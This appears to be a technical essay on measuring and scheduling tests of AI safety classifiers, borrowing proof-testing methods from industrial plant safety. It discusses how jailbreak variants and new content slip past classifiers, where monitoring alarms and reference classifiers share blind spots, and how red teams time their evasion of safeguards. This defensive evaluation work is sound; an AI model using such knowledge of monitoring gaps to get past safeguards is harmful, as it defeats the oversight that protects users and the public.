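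The comparison is only fair if the set stays out of the training data. A classifier trained on the items, or on paraphrases of them, may recognize them without recognizing anything else. For example, to close a gap, Anthropic prompts language models to write variations of a reported jailbreak and trains the classifier on those. If the golden set contains the same jailbreak, the score will rise even if the classifier has learned nothing more general. Items from past incidents therefore belong in their own group, which shows only whether an old gap has reopened. Even without training on the set, a team that tries thirty versions of a classifier and releases the one with the best score has fitted it slightly to the set.

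### Why the set ages

A golden set gets easier over time, because developers repair the gaps it reveals while users move on to other phrasings. Its labels can also go out of date. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes, the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, and retrained it, after which biology blocks fell by about 85%. A golden set with labels from the launch would count many of the newly allowed answers as misses.

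Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate. A classifier that had stopped working would also cause a large drop in blocks, and only tests on relabelled items can show whether that is the cause. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 now allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so any item that asks for this needs a new label.

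The operator should number each version of the set and record every item's source, date, label and the rule it tests. When the operator replaces items, it should score the current classifier on both the old set and the new one. If the classifier catches 95% of the harmful items in the old set and 91% in the new one, the 4-point difference comes from the change in items. Without both scores, it would look as if the classifier had got worse.

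### How many items the set needs

Suppose the classifier blocks all n harmful items in a category. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

Finding no misses in 300 items puts the miss rate below 1%. XSTest divides its 200 harmful prompts among ten types, or about 20 each, and a perfect score on 20 prompts only puts the miss rate for that type below 14%.

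The same limit applies to false alarms. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested a classifier for nuclear-weapons questions on a few hundred synthetic prompts, with labels validated by the agency. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms in 80 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%. In live use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East.

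It takes a different calculation to detect a change. If the miss rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the number of harmful items needed is about

n ≈ [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the miss rate (80% power). If recall falls from 95% to 90%, p₀ is 0.05, p₁ is 0.10 and n is about 150. This assumes that the operator knows the old recall accurately.

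The operator has to set the alarm at a whole number of misses. With 150 items and an alarm at 12 misses, a classifier whose recall has fallen to 90% triggers the alarm 83% of the time, and one still at 95% triggers it 7.5% of the time. Raising the threshold to 13 misses lowers these rates to 75% and 3.9%.

| Aim | Harmful items needed |
|---|---|
| Show a miss rate below 5%, with no misses | 59 |
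| Show a miss rate below 1%, with no misses | 300 |
| Show a miss rate below 0.1%, with no misses | 3,000 |
| Detect a fall in recall from 95% to 90% | 150 |
| Detect a fall in recall from 99% to 98% | 800 |

These numbers apply to each category separately. If a set has 20 categories, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator should expect an average of one false alarm per run of the whole set. Reducing that to one in 20 runs takes about 300 items per category instead of 150, or 6,000 harmful items in total. Writing and labelling that many items is a lot of work, so an operator may reasonably accept more false alarms and check each one with extra items.

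The calculations also assume that the items are a fair sample of the harmful traffic in their category. As with an end-to-end test, a single changed verdict on an old item shows that something has changed. The larger numbers of items are needed to find out whether the miss rate has risen on items outside the set.

### How an average hides a failed category

A single overall score can hide a collapse. Suppose one category makes up 2% of the harmful items, and the classifier's recall for it falls from 95% to 40%. The overall recall falls by

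0.02 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.011

or 1.1 points. In a set with 1,000 harmful items, 20 belong to this category. The classifier used to catch 19 of them and now catches 8, so the total falls from 950 to 939. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 7 from one random sample of 1,000 items to another, so few people would investigate a drop of 11. Anyone who looked at the category by itself would see the problem at once.

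Something similar happened with Meta's Llama Guard. Kang and colleagues tested several releases on twelve groups of items. Between Llama Guard 3 (8B) and Llama Guard 4, average recall over all twelve groups rose from 37.1% to 40.5%, but recall fell from 38.7% to 3.8% on items based on the EU's AI Act and from 24.5% to 3.4% on items based on its data protection law, GDPR. Meta may never have intended the model to enforce these laws, so the drop isn't necessarily a fault. But a company relying on it for that purpose would have lost nearly all its protection despite the higher average.

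Artificial Analysis limits this problem by giving its three test sets equal weight. If it had pooled their 7,232 prompts, the largest set, ToxicChat, would have supplied 70% of the total. Equal weights don't correct imbalances between categories within each set. Only about 7% of ToxicChat's 5,083 prompts are toxic, so even this large set has just 360 or so prompts for measuring recall.

An operator who needs one number for the adapted formula can average the categories' miss rates, weighting each by the category's share of harmful traffic. The golden set doesn't have to follow those shares, so a category that makes up 0.1% of traffic can still have 300 items.

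### Reading Anthropic's results from May 2025

Before releasing its biological-weapons classifiers, Anthropic tested them on three sets of questions. It counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP (a public set of questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge), 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, and 100% of the questions from an internal trial about planning an attack.

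The two lower figures don't measure recall, because both public sets leave out the most hazardous questions and Anthropic therefore didn't expect to block everything in them. Unless each question is labeled as permitted or forbidden under the policy, a score of 64.6% could come from a good classifier that rightly passes many permitted questions or from a poor one that misses many forbidden ones. The 100% is easier to interpret, but its strength as evidence depends on the number of questions. A perfect score on 30 questions would put the miss rate below 9.5%, and one on 300 would put it below 1%.

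The 99.7% that Anthropic reported for disguised questions comes from about 10,000 variants of only 25 questions, made with known jailbreak techniques. If these were 10,000 independent trials, the true miss rate would lie between about 0.2% and 0.4%. But variants of one question share its subject and vocabulary, so a classifier that recognizes one is likely to recognize many others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of variants per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 400 variants per question and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 10,000 variants are equivalent to about 240 independent trials, or to 25 if ρ were 1.

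The techniques also repeat, which may matter more. Suppose Anthropic applied each of 400 techniques once to each of the 25 questions. A technique that defeated the classifier every time would cause 25 misses, or 0.25% of the 10,000 prompts. A score of 99.7% means about 30 misses, so the classifier could score that well even if one technique worked on every question, and an attacker who found that technique would use only that one. The operator should therefore report results by question and by technique as well as in total. Anthropic's test also covered only techniques that Anthropic already knew.

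Newer results are better in some respects but don't include a miss rate for each category. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later Anthropic system that refused 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier one. No attacker found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight target questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. That is good evidence that the classifiers are hard to beat, but an operator can't use it to tell which kinds of harmful content they miss.

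### How plants estimate coverage

Coverage (C) is the share of hidden failures that a test reveals. It is a property of the golden set and can't be calculated from a classifier's score on that set, because a score such as recall describes the classifier.

Plant engineers usually estimate coverage with a *failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis* (FMEDA), which examines a device part by part. According to Goble, the engineer asks how each part's failure would affect the product, whether the automatic diagnostics would detect that failure and, if not, whether the proof test would. The engineer then assigns a rate to each failure and calculates coverage from those rates, as in HSE's valve example.

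Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes for Emergency Shutdown Valves*, did this for a valve much like the one on the reactor's feed pipe. One entry is a spring in the solenoid valve that releases the air holding the main valve open. The spring breaks at a rate of 26 FIT (failures per billion hours), which prevents the main valve from closing. A test that tries to close the main valve completely always reveals this, so all 26 FIT count as revealed. The same test doesn't reveal a worn seat that lets fluid leak past the closed valve. Across all the parts, dangerous failures came to 1,021 FIT, and coverage was 82%.

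This calculation depends heavily on expert judgement. Kriescher repeated it with seven sets of failure rates, taken from databases, certificates, a standard and three experienced engineers. The rate for one small part of the solenoid valve ranged from 1 to 220 FIT. The total ranged from about 500 to 2,200 FIT, yet coverage only ranged from 71% to 87%. Coverage varies less because it is a ratio, so doubling every failure rate leaves it unchanged. The results also agreed partly because all seven calculations used the same list of failure modes, and the same three engineers judged which failures were dangerous. The analysis left out accessories such as pressure regulators, which can also cause dangerous failures.

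Kriescher also estimated a coverage of 81% to 87% from the maintenance records of 387 valves. But this estimate relied on the assumption that the test reveals every valve that fails to close or closes too slowly. Published estimates for the same kind of test range from 35% to 90%, partly because some require the valve to close without leaking. For the earlier example valve, with yearly tests and a full review after 15 years, the PFDavg is 0.051 at 35% coverage and 0.012 at 90%.

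An operator can find failures that no test covers by asking Goble's questions about each way a classifier might fail. For example, a golden set that runs offline won't reveal a forgotten route. It can reveal that a vendor has retrained a hosted model, but it will reveal a raised threshold only if the test uses the live setting. The operator can't turn these answers into a percentage, because classifiers have no equivalent of the valve industry's databases, which are themselves poor.

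### Estimating a golden set's coverage

Alternatively, the operator can damage copies of the classifier on purpose and check whether the golden set reveals each fault. The operator might retrain a copy without any examples of one kind of fraud, cut every input off after 500 characters, or raise the threshold for one category. The operator should use a separate sample of traffic to confirm that each copy has become worse. If the set reveals 16 of 20 such faults, the estimated coverage is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%.

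The coverage estimate depends on how severe the planted faults are. Suppose a category has 20 items and the alarm goes off at four misses. A fall in recall from 95% to 40% will almost certainly trigger the alarm, but a fall to 90% has only a 13% chance of doing so. Planting faults usually overestimates coverage because engineers tend to choose large, tidy faults they already know about, many of which they had in mind when they built the set. Planting each fault at several strengths reduces the bias from severity but not from familiarity.

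Another method is to hold out whole categories. The operator removes one category from the golden set, takes a version of the classifier that has become worse in that category, and checks whether the remaining items show any sign of the decline. Repeating this for every category gives a rough estimate of how often the set would reveal a failure in an area its makers had overlooked. The Llama Guard results are discouraging because recall rose in all ten groups other than the two based on EU law, so a set without items from those two groups would have shown only improvement.

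Anthropic held items out by date instead, though it did so to test a repair. It split about 16,000 prompts from an attack exercise into an earlier and a later half. Before retraining, 11% of the later attacks succeeded. After Anthropic retrained the classifier on variations of the earlier half, 0.53% did. The later attacks must therefore have had much in common with the earlier ones, and a golden set built from the earlier half would probably have revealed most of the same weaknesses. But all the prompts came from one exercise, and a new kind of attack next year may have much less in common with them, so this method tends to overestimate a golden set's coverage. Holding out categories has the same bias, because someone had already thought of each category before removing it.

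The operator can also check whether the golden set, as it stood just before each past incident, would have revealed the failure. The check needs that earlier version because the team will have since added the incident to the set. A golden set would not have revealed the missing classifiers on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, because an offline set never passes through those platforms. It would have revealed the change in Perspective's scores between 2020 and 2023, which Pozzobon and colleagues found by rescoring a fixed collection.

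If the set would have revealed 6 of 12 incidents, the estimated coverage is 50%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 79%. In the earlier example with six new kinds of harmful content a year, a monthly test and a yearly review, added misses would be 2.4 percentage points at 21% coverage and 0.8 at 79%.

Incident records can make the golden set's coverage look too low or too high. If the set reveals a gap before anyone exploits it, the gap may never appear in the records, which makes coverage look too low. To avoid this, the operator can count every failure that an independent source finds, such as a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, whether or not the set revealed it first. The opposite bias is harder to remove, because failures that nobody has discovered aren't in the records, and the golden set has probably missed most of them.

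None of these methods samples failures that nobody has yet imagined or run into, so true coverage is probably lower than the estimates. An operator who needs a single value of C for the formula should start with the lowest estimate.

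## Shadow testing and automatic checks on live traffic

Live traffic shows what people are sending now, which may include content that nobody thought to put in a golden set. In *shadow testing*, the operator runs another classifier on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. The Amazon Web Services guide *Create a shadow test* describes the usual arrangement, in which the production version answers every request and the shadow version receives copies of some percentage of them.

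To test a safety classifier this way, the operator stores both verdicts with each copied item, and people label a sample of the disagreements against the written policy. An item is a confirmed miss if the live classifier passed it, the shadow classifier flagged it, and a person judges it harmful. If the shadow classifier flagged D items that the live classifier passed, and people find h harmful items among the n of these they label, the live classifier missed about D × h/n items that the shadow classifier caught.

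The shadow classifier may be a candidate to replace the live one, and the test then helps the operator decide whether to switch. Or it may be a *reference*, a stronger and slower model that never goes into service and is used to find what the live classifier misses.

### Approving a new version

Nearly all live traffic is harmless, so a shadow test of a candidate mostly reveals false alarms that nobody predicted. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for fabricated content in an AI agent's output. On its first day in shadow mode, a rule for catching repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat. The developers fixed the rule the same day, before it could do any harm, and the checker then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

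The false alarm did not come back on those days, but a checker that had stopped working would also have raised no alarms. Better evidence that the checker still worked comes from an offline test that the developers reran after the fix. In that test, the checker handled all six bad cases correctly and raised no alarm on four good ones.

Anthropic measured the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a shadow deployment on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025, and January 1, 2026. This produced the 0.05% flag rate mentioned earlier, against 0.38% for an older system. The paper also reports a rate of 0.073% for its own version of the previous generation, and compared with that version, the new design cut flags by only about a third. An intermediate design flagged 0.036%, less than the final system. The final system's first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic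 to the second stage, which uses more compute, so this share affects how much compute the whole system needs.

A flag rate alone is not enough to work out the miss rate. At 0.05%, the system flags 500 exchanges in every million. Those could be all the harmful exchanges in that million, or 500 out of 5,000, a miss rate of 90%. They could also all be false alarms. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, found that dedicated safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms but could miss more, especially outside their documented categories. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

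Before approving a candidate classifier with a lower flag rate, the operator should have people label the items that the old version blocked and the new one would pass, to determine whether each is a corrected false alarm or a new miss.

### Re-examining the classifier in service

A reference can be better than the live classifier because its results aren't needed immediately. Anthropic gives this reason for its own offline monitoring, which doesn't face the limits on delay and computing power that apply to real-time classifiers.

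A reference also makes much better use of labellers' time. The service in the earlier example handled a million items a day and missed 50 of the 1,000 harmful ones, so a person reading 1,000 passed items at random would usually find no misses. Suppose a reference catches 35 of those 50 and also flags 0.5% of the harmless items that the live classifier passed. It would then flag about 5,000 of the passed items, and a person reading 1,000 of these would find about seven misses. If the reference raised a tenth as many false alarms, it would flag only about 530, and a small team could read them all.

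The 15 misses that the reference doesn't catch are harder to deal with. A smaller example shows their effect on the estimate. The live classifier misses 10 of 100 harmful items, and the reference catches 7 of those 10.

| | Reference catches | Reference misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live classifier catches | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Live classifier misses | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

An operator who has people label every item flagged by either classifier finds 97 harmful ones and calculates a miss rate of 7/97, or 7.2%. The true rate is 10%, because both classifiers passed three more harmful items, which nobody labeled.

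The 7 confirmed misses still set a firm limit. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, derive such a limit from user reports that a platform has confirmed. If the platform correctly removed T harmful items and has confirmed C misses, then

recall ≤ T/(T + C)

Here that gives 90/97, so recall is at most 92.8%. The limit holds however the operator found the misses, because an unrepresentative selection can only make it looser. It assumes that T includes harmful items removed by any other route, and that the labels are right. If up to a share δ of the confirmed misses may be mislabelled, C becomes (1 − δ)C.

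The limit can show that a classifier falls short of its target, but it cannot show that the classifier meets it. With no confirmed misses, the formula allows a recall of 100%, whatever the true recall is. Agarwal and colleagues want such a result reported as "no contradiction detected", with a separate category for checks that could not have found anything.

### Misses that both classifiers share

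If the two classifiers' misses were independent, the operator could estimate the number of hidden misses, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. The estimate is the number only the live classifier caught, times the number only the reference caught, divided by the number both caught. In the example, this gives 4 × 7/86, or about 0.3 hidden misses, but the true number is 3.

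The estimate is far too low because the misses are not independent. The reference catches 96% of the items that the live classifier catches but only 70% of those it misses, since an obscure or oddly phrased request is hard for both. Agarwal and colleagues reject using this method to estimate wrongful removals from audits and appeals, which are not independent either because a blatant mistake is more likely to turn up in both.

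Similar training data makes the problem worse. If neither classifier saw a code word in training, both will probably miss it. If both learned from the same labels, and the labellers misread a policy rule, both will repeat the error. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports strongly correlated errors between two neural networks trained on the same table of data.

Large language models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't apply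 to safety classifiers, which have only two possible verdicts and so always agree when both are wrong. The paper also used one model's answers to grade the others, which is closer to shadow testing. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, particularly those from the grader's own company.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on 568 forecasting questions, and lists overlapping training data as one likely cause. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they seem, because even models with nothing in common would make some of the same errors when events surprise every sensible forecaster.

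Agreement between two such classifiers adds little evidence that an item is harmless. In the example service, about one passed item in 20,000 is harmful. If the reference classifier catches 70% of the live classifier's misses, an item that both pass has about a one in 66,000 chance of being harmful. If it catches only 10%, the chance is about one in 22,000.

An operator can look for a reference classifier that makes different mistakes from the deployed one. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three open safety classifiers and found that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), while Llama Guard was the outlier. A company that runs Qwen3Guard would probably learn more from comparing it with Llama Guard than with MD-Judge, but it would also have to read more disagreements that arise only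 because the two classifiers define harm differently.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they have no perfect test to compare a new one with. One method, discrepancy analysis, applies a further test only to patients on whom the first two tests disagree. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that researchers are usually advised against this method because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers the terms positive and negative agreement to sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity when the reference is imperfect. An operator could likewise report "agreement with the reference" unless people have also labelled items that both classifiers passed.

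An operator with a set of known misses can directly measure the share that the reference catches. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on its bug bounty systems to see how many successful attempts they identify. If a reference catches 7 of 10 known misses, the 7 misses found in the traffic suggest a true total of 7/0.7, or 10. With so few cases, the reference's catch rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, which puts the total between about 8 and 20. Bounty hunters' successes may also differ from ordinary misses, so the operator should add misses from user reports and past incidents.

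### Sampling what both classifiers pass

The remaining way to find shared misses is to label some of the traffic that neither classifier flagged. In the example service, that traffic is about 989,000 items a day, 15 of which are misses. If people read 1,000 of these at random and find nothing harmful, there could still be nearly 3,000 misses a day. To lower that limit to 50, they would have to read about 59,000 items and find no misses.

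*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Each day, a language model separate from the models that enforce the policy labels 10,000 to 100,000 items for each policy area.

The system selects each item with a chance proportional to its views times its risk score from the enforcement models, plus a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. To correct for this uneven selection, the calculation weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance, so an item with a chance of 1 in 1,000 counts as 1,000 items. For the same number of labels, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

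The gain is smaller for misses that the scoring model also rates as safe. These items rarely enter the sample, and when one does, it counts for so many others that the day's estimate jumps. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less informative in a simulation, the estimate stayed correct on average, but its confidence interval became 63% wider.

The labelling model's false alarms also cause problems when harm is rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its findings are wrong. Among the example service's passed items, where one in 20,000 is harmful, it would produce 20 false findings for every real one. But 0.1% of 59,000 items is only 59, so people can check every finding by hand. Checking findings doesn't reveal the harmful items the model misses, and the reference may miss the same ones. Pinterest therefore also has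 people label a random part of each day's sample.

### Automatic monitoring as a diagnostic

Shadow tests need people to label items, so an operator runs them at intervals. Automatic checks, the counterpart of a plant's diagnostics, run on all traffic and need no labels. Simple ones count missing verdicts and time-outs or plot the block rate. But the block rate can stay almost level while the classifier misses many more items, as the earlier examples showed.

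*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proposes a check for harmful items that a safety classifier has missed. It adds two probes to the classifier, one for items classified as safe and one for items classified as unsafe. Each probe uses the classifier's internal numbers to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. Both learn from examples that a language model has labelled according to the operator's policy. If a probe puts the probability below 50%, the system reverses the verdict. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier alone had let through.

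The alarm uses the same probabilities. For each kind of verdict, it counts how many have a probability below 50% and how many below 95%, and compares these counts with their normal rates. A running total grows while doubtful verdicts arrive faster than normal and shrinks when their rate returns to normal. The alarm goes off when the total passes a set limit.

To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu removed ten categories of harm from the probes' training data. They then mixed each category into ordinary traffic to Llama Guard 3, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs (ten per category). When it did, the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, and roughly 420 items from it had arrived.

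That is a good result for a sudden flood of new content, but 11.5% of all traffic is a very large share. In the example service, a new kind of content that makes up 1% of harmful traffic amounts to ten items a day out of a million, and this alarm would almost certainly not detect it. Proof tests are still needed to find such small gaps. Because the alarm already catches the large, easy failures, the operator should recalculate the proof tests' coverage for the failures that remain, as an engineer does after improving a plant's diagnostics.

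False alarms, which occurred in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic, also limit its use. A service with a million items a day processes 19,000 in less than half an hour, so at the same settings it could expect about eight false alarms a day. Stricter settings would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. A standard statistical check for shifts in the distribution of scores also detected all 100 floods, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. An operator who wants only an alarm might reasonably choose this check.

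The probes can also be repaired without retraining the classifier. After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. The repair succeeds if recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its earlier level and the false-alarm rate is no more than 5 points above its earlier level. If the repair fails, the operator can label more items, up to 1,500 in all. Repairs succeeded within this budget in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. With as many labels as the data allowed, the number rose to 87.

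"Repaired" overstates the result in some of the 79 successful episodes. Recall improved in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The test of 300 items is also small. In one episode it contained only 47 harmful items, so a single item moved recall by about 2 points. In an episode where every repair had failed, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier, then found that the probes passed a larger test of 2,820 items without fine-tuning.

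Sandoval and Topcu warn that changes can go undetected if they don't affect the monitored counts. They tested this by introducing several new categories one after another and resetting the normal rates after each repair. In two of five sequences, a later category (fraud in one, material harm in the other) never set off the alarm because the new normal rates already included so much earlier harmful content. Nobody labelled anything without an alarm, so the experiment could not establish whether the new category did any damage. Sandoval and Topcu simulated all the changes in traffic and haven't tried the method on a live service.

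Someone who rents a hosted classifier can't use these probes, because the vendor doesn't expose the model's internal numbers. A version that reads only the confidence score does much worse. With Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, it caught 10% of the harmful items that the classifier had let through, while the full version caught 35%. *CorrectGuard* (2026) instead trains a separate model to judge whether the verdict is right from the input and the verdict alone. Each classifier needs its own such model, because each makes different mistakes. If the vendor changes the classifier without notice, the operator would be relying on a model trained on the old classifier's errors.

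## Choosing how often to run each test

Automatic checks run on every item, but the operator must decide when to run end-to-end tests, golden sets, shadow tests and full reviews. The operator can base the interval on a target average miss rate or on how quickly harm develops, and some events, such as a model update, require an immediate test. Using only one of these criteria can be a mistake, because a schedule that keeps the average miss rate low may still leave a single dangerous gap open for months.

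### Working back from a target miss rate

A plant engineer starts from the SIL that the plant needs and works out the longest τ that meets it. The adapted formula for a classifier's average miss rate allows the same calculation. If M is the highest average the operator will accept, and only one failure mode matters, then

τ ≤ (2/C) · [(M − m₀)/(f·s) − (1 − C)·T/2 − r]

The average time a gap may stay open is (M − m₀)/(f·s). To find how much of this is available for the routine test, the operator subtracts the time lost to gaps that wait for the full review and the time for repairs.

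The earlier example has six new kinds of harmful content a year, each 1% of harmful traffic, with a baseline miss rate of 5%, coverage of 50% and a yearly review. If the operator's target miss rate is 7%, a gap may stay open for four months on average. Gaps that the routine test can't reveal account for three months of that average, and the remaining month allows a routine test every four months. If each repair takes two weeks, the interval between routine tests falls to about nine weeks.

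The required interval shrinks quickly as the target gets stricter. Again leaving out repairs, a target of 6.6% requires a test every 24 days, and no interval can meet a target of 6.5%. An operator whose calculation gives an interval of a few days should suspect that the test is too weak, and look for better coverage before running it more often.

No standard gives a value of M for a classifier, but one published figure could serve. In May 2025, Anthropic said it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten. Treated as a PFDavg, this is 0.1 to 0.2, which is at best at the weak end of SIL 1. The comparison is a little harsh because most jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse.

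Suppose four such jailbreaks became public each year. A limit of one day in ten, or about 36 days a year, would then allow each to last nine days on average. If a fix took five days, four days would remain for finding the jailbreak. A jailbreak appears, on average, halfway between two regular tests, so a test that always found it would have to run about every eight days.

Four universal jailbreaks a year may be an overestimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) stated that the company knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak in more than six months. But seeing none in six months is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about six a year, and the statement covers only jailbreaks that Anthropic had heard about.

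### How long harm takes to develop

Ten one-week gaps count the same in an average as one ten-week gap. This is reasonable for insults, because each one does its harm when somebody reads it. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon probably needs answers over weeks or months, and gets much more from one long gap than from ten short ones.

For harm of this kind the operator has to limit the longest time a gap can stay open. Let G be the time from the failure of the safeguards until the risk becomes unacceptable. In the worst case a gap opens just after a test, so the next test finds it τ later and the repair then takes r. The schedule is short enough if

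τ + r < G

Here τ isn't halved, because the rule concerns the worst case and not the average.

Estimating G is the difficult part. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do it. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help amateurs cause large-scale harm.

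The developer first asks a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long each member spends evading the safeguards. A model then converts this delay into risk. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that an amateur succeeds after working for time t with an unguarded assistant, and p_post(t) the same chance with safeguards in place. If the amateur makes Q requests per day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r), then

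p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

(In this equation r is the number of requests, not the repair time.) The safeguards stretch the project without changing its steps. For example, a project that needs 60 requests at two a day takes 30 days. If each answer requires another day of jailbreaking, the project takes 90 days, and anyone willing to spend only two months gives up. The developer combines the stretched curve with estimates of how long people would persist, how many would try and how much damage a success would do. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to get the risk the assistant adds.

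To find G, Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which amateurs start their projects at different times. At some point a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working entirely. Because every project still takes time, the risk climbs gradually as people make faster progress, then levels off. In the example simulation, it crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer allows itself one month to respond by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant.

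The paper doesn't compare test intervals, but its figures are enough to choose one for this example. With monthly tests, the developer would find and fix a gap within two months. With quarterly tests, that could take four months, one month longer than the three allowed. A test every two months would use up all three months and leave no margin.

Other developers shouldn't copy these numbers. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response arbitrary, and the three months come from the example settings of what they describe as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. This is probably its weakest assumption, because a jailbreak that spreads online can attract more people, and the risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

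The rule also depends on the test finding the gap. Suppose each test has an independent 50% chance of doing so. With monthly testing, there are usually two tests in the first two months of a gap, which gives a 75% chance of finding it in time. Weekly testing would give eight chances and a probability above 99%. But tests are independent only if something changes between them, such as the people attacking the classifier or the items they use. A golden set that lacks the right item will miss the gap every week. Only the full review can then find it, so T has to satisfy the rule in place of τ. In this example, the review would have to happen more often than every two months.

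### The case for continuous evaluation

Clymer and colleagues think continuous evaluation is generally the right approach, because a developer who tests periodically has to extrapolate how much easier evasion will become before the next test, which they consider very difficult. In their proposal, a red team keeps working after release and may spend months searching for ways past the safeguards. Its members search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on the dark web, as real attackers could. A bug bounty programme could do the same job. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked on Clymer and colleagues' paper. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* makes a similar recommendation, describing a continuous signal of risk that lets a developer respond quickly.

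A continuous search also has an interval, because it takes time to find anything. If a gap is equally likely to be found on any day, the chance that it remains hidden after time t is e^(−t/d), where d is the average time to discovery. Finding 95% of gaps within two months requires a d of about 20 days. An operator can estimate d from how long each reported gap had been open, but this estimate will be too short because it omits the gaps that nobody reports.

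Some harm develops too fast for periodic testing to prevent it. Clymer and colleagues point out that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. They doubt that a developer could update the safeguards quickly enough, and leave the problem to future work. Under the rule, no test interval helps when r alone is longer than G. The operator then has to catch faults before release, or be able to cut off access within hours during the repair.

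### How fast a classifier decays

The target calculation needs an estimate of how fast a classifier gets worse, and some of the clearest measurements come from outside AI safety. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (*From Competition to Collaboration*, 2026) trained a classifier to predict which questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, would attract many views. The training data were questions from April 23 to July 22, 2024, with the most viewed 40% as positive examples and the least viewed 40% as negative ones. They then scored the classifier on new questions every week for a year.

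The classifier's ROC-AUC began at about 0.76. After 52 weeks without retraining, it was below 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Fono and colleagues also retrained a second copy every 13 weeks on all the data collected by then. That copy mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70 but jumped to about 0.80 in each week it was retrained.

Quarterly retraining therefore prevented the collapse but not the decay between updates. If the classifier lost 0.31 over the year at a steady pace, it would lose about 0.08 per quarter, and a copy restored to 0.76 each quarter would average 0.72. The retrained copy did worse than that for most of the year. The peaks of 0.80 may also overstate its performance, since it is unclear from the description whether the retraining data already included questions from the same week.

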